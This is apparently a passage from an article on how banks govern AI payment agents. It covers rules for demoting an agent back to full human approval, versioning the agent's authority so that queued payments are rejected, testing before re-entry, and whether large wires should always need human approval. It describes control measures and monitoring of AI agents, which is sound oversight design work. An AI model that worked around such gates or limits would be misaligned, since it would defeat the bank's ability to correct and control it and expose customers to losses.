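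The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust may be part of the reason. If so, bank employees might also carry their trust over to a new model that hasn't yet earned it, which is a good reason to have software enforce the return to full approval.

### Demotion and re-entry

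Banks should promote an agent slowly and demote it quickly, because a mistaken demotion costs a few dollars per payment while a mistaken promotion can cost far more. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, applies the same principle. Teams demote an AI system immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles with too many errors, or when they lack the capacity to check its work. Any team member can demote it without formal approval.

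A bank could program its approval gate with the following rules.

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| One serious error, such as a payment to a thief | Every action type that uses the same tool returns to full approval |
| Too many errors in the sample | That action type returns to full approval |
| A new model, prompt or tool | Every affected action type returns to full approval |
| Reviewers fall behind on the sample | The gate cuts the agent's volume to what they can review |
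| A circuit breaker halts the agent | The agent restarts under full approval |

The bank has to decide how many errors are too many. Suppose it promoted an agent on evidence of fewer than 1 error in 10,000, and reviewers check 100 of its payments a day. If the agent's true error rate is 1 in 10,000, the 2,000 payments checked over 20 working days will contain at least one error 18% of the time and at least two about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 1 in 500, that sample will contain at least two errors 91% of the time. Two errors in 20 days is therefore a reasonable trigger for minor mistakes.

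Demotion also has to apply to payments already in the queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. In the paper's example, an agent gets permission for a trade under version 41, but new evidence reduces its trading limit before the trade goes out. The current version becomes 42, and the software rejects the trade until the agent gets permission again. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, but the same numbering would stop a bank from releasing payments that the agent queued before its demotion.

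If a bank returns 400 payments a day to full human approval, checking them at three minutes each takes 20 hours a day. The bank should either keep enough trained staff in reserve or cut the agent's volume until the remaining checkers can keep up.

Before re-entry, someone independent of the developers should confirm the cause of the failure and test the repair on the failed case and variations. If the repair changed the agent, the count of clean actions resets to zero. If the cause was outside the agent, such as a corrupted supplier file, much of the old record may still be valid. The risk committee should decide how much of it to keep, and the agent should restart with lower limits, as it does after a circuit breaker trips.

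### The comparison with a signing limit

Banks also relax controls on people. A new employee might be able to approve payments of up to $10,000, and a manager might raise that limit to $50,000 after a good year. An agent's limit similarly starts low, and someone other than the agent decides when to raise it.

Before relaxing approval, a bank needs more evidence about an agent than it would about an employee, as well as limits that software enforces. An employee who approves 20 payments a day handles 5,000 a year, and a year without errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,700. A manager raises the employee's limit anyway because the employee has a job to lose, asks a colleague when something looks odd, and takes more care over a $50,000 payment than a $500 one. Shajari argues that such safeguards have no straightforward equivalent in software, and that companies can't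 assume an agent will recognize exceptional circumstances and hold back.

A fault in a model can affect every agent that uses it, while an employee's bad habit usually affects only that person's work. However, a bank can test an agent on 30,000 old invoices over a weekend, which would be impractical with an employee.

### Whether some approvals should be permanent

Jarmak's ladder always requires some human approval, however good an agent's record becomes. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that need human approval, though it also recommends adjusting the level of approval to the risk. Matt Pearce of i2c, a payments technology company, expects people to keep reviewing high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years, according to PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026).

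Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms at Bank of England roundtables urged a shift from human approval to testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Both have a financial interest in this view, since the firms would save money on checkers and Anthropic sells agents, but the argument is reasonable for actions that a bank can reverse.

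For the largest payments, the two views lead to nearly the same result. Suppose two checkers approve each $250,000 wire, at a combined cost of $6.50, and together catch 91% of errors. If an error loses the whole amount, approval breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 35,000. Showing that an agent is below that rate would take about 105,000 error-free wires. At 20 per business day, that would take 21 years, and the bank will replace the model long before then.

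The two sides could still disagree about whether simulated wires should count towards the 105,000. A bank could run that many in a few days. They would be good evidence about duplicate invoices and misread amounts but much weaker evidence about fraud, because a test can include only the tricks its designers have thought of. For now, this is a good reason to keep having people approve large, irreversible payments.

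Those who want to base approval rules on evidence can fairly ask for the same evidence about the human checkers. If a test with planted errors shows that the two checkers together catch only 10% of bad wires, the bank should change how they review them, whether or not it intends to require their approval permanently.
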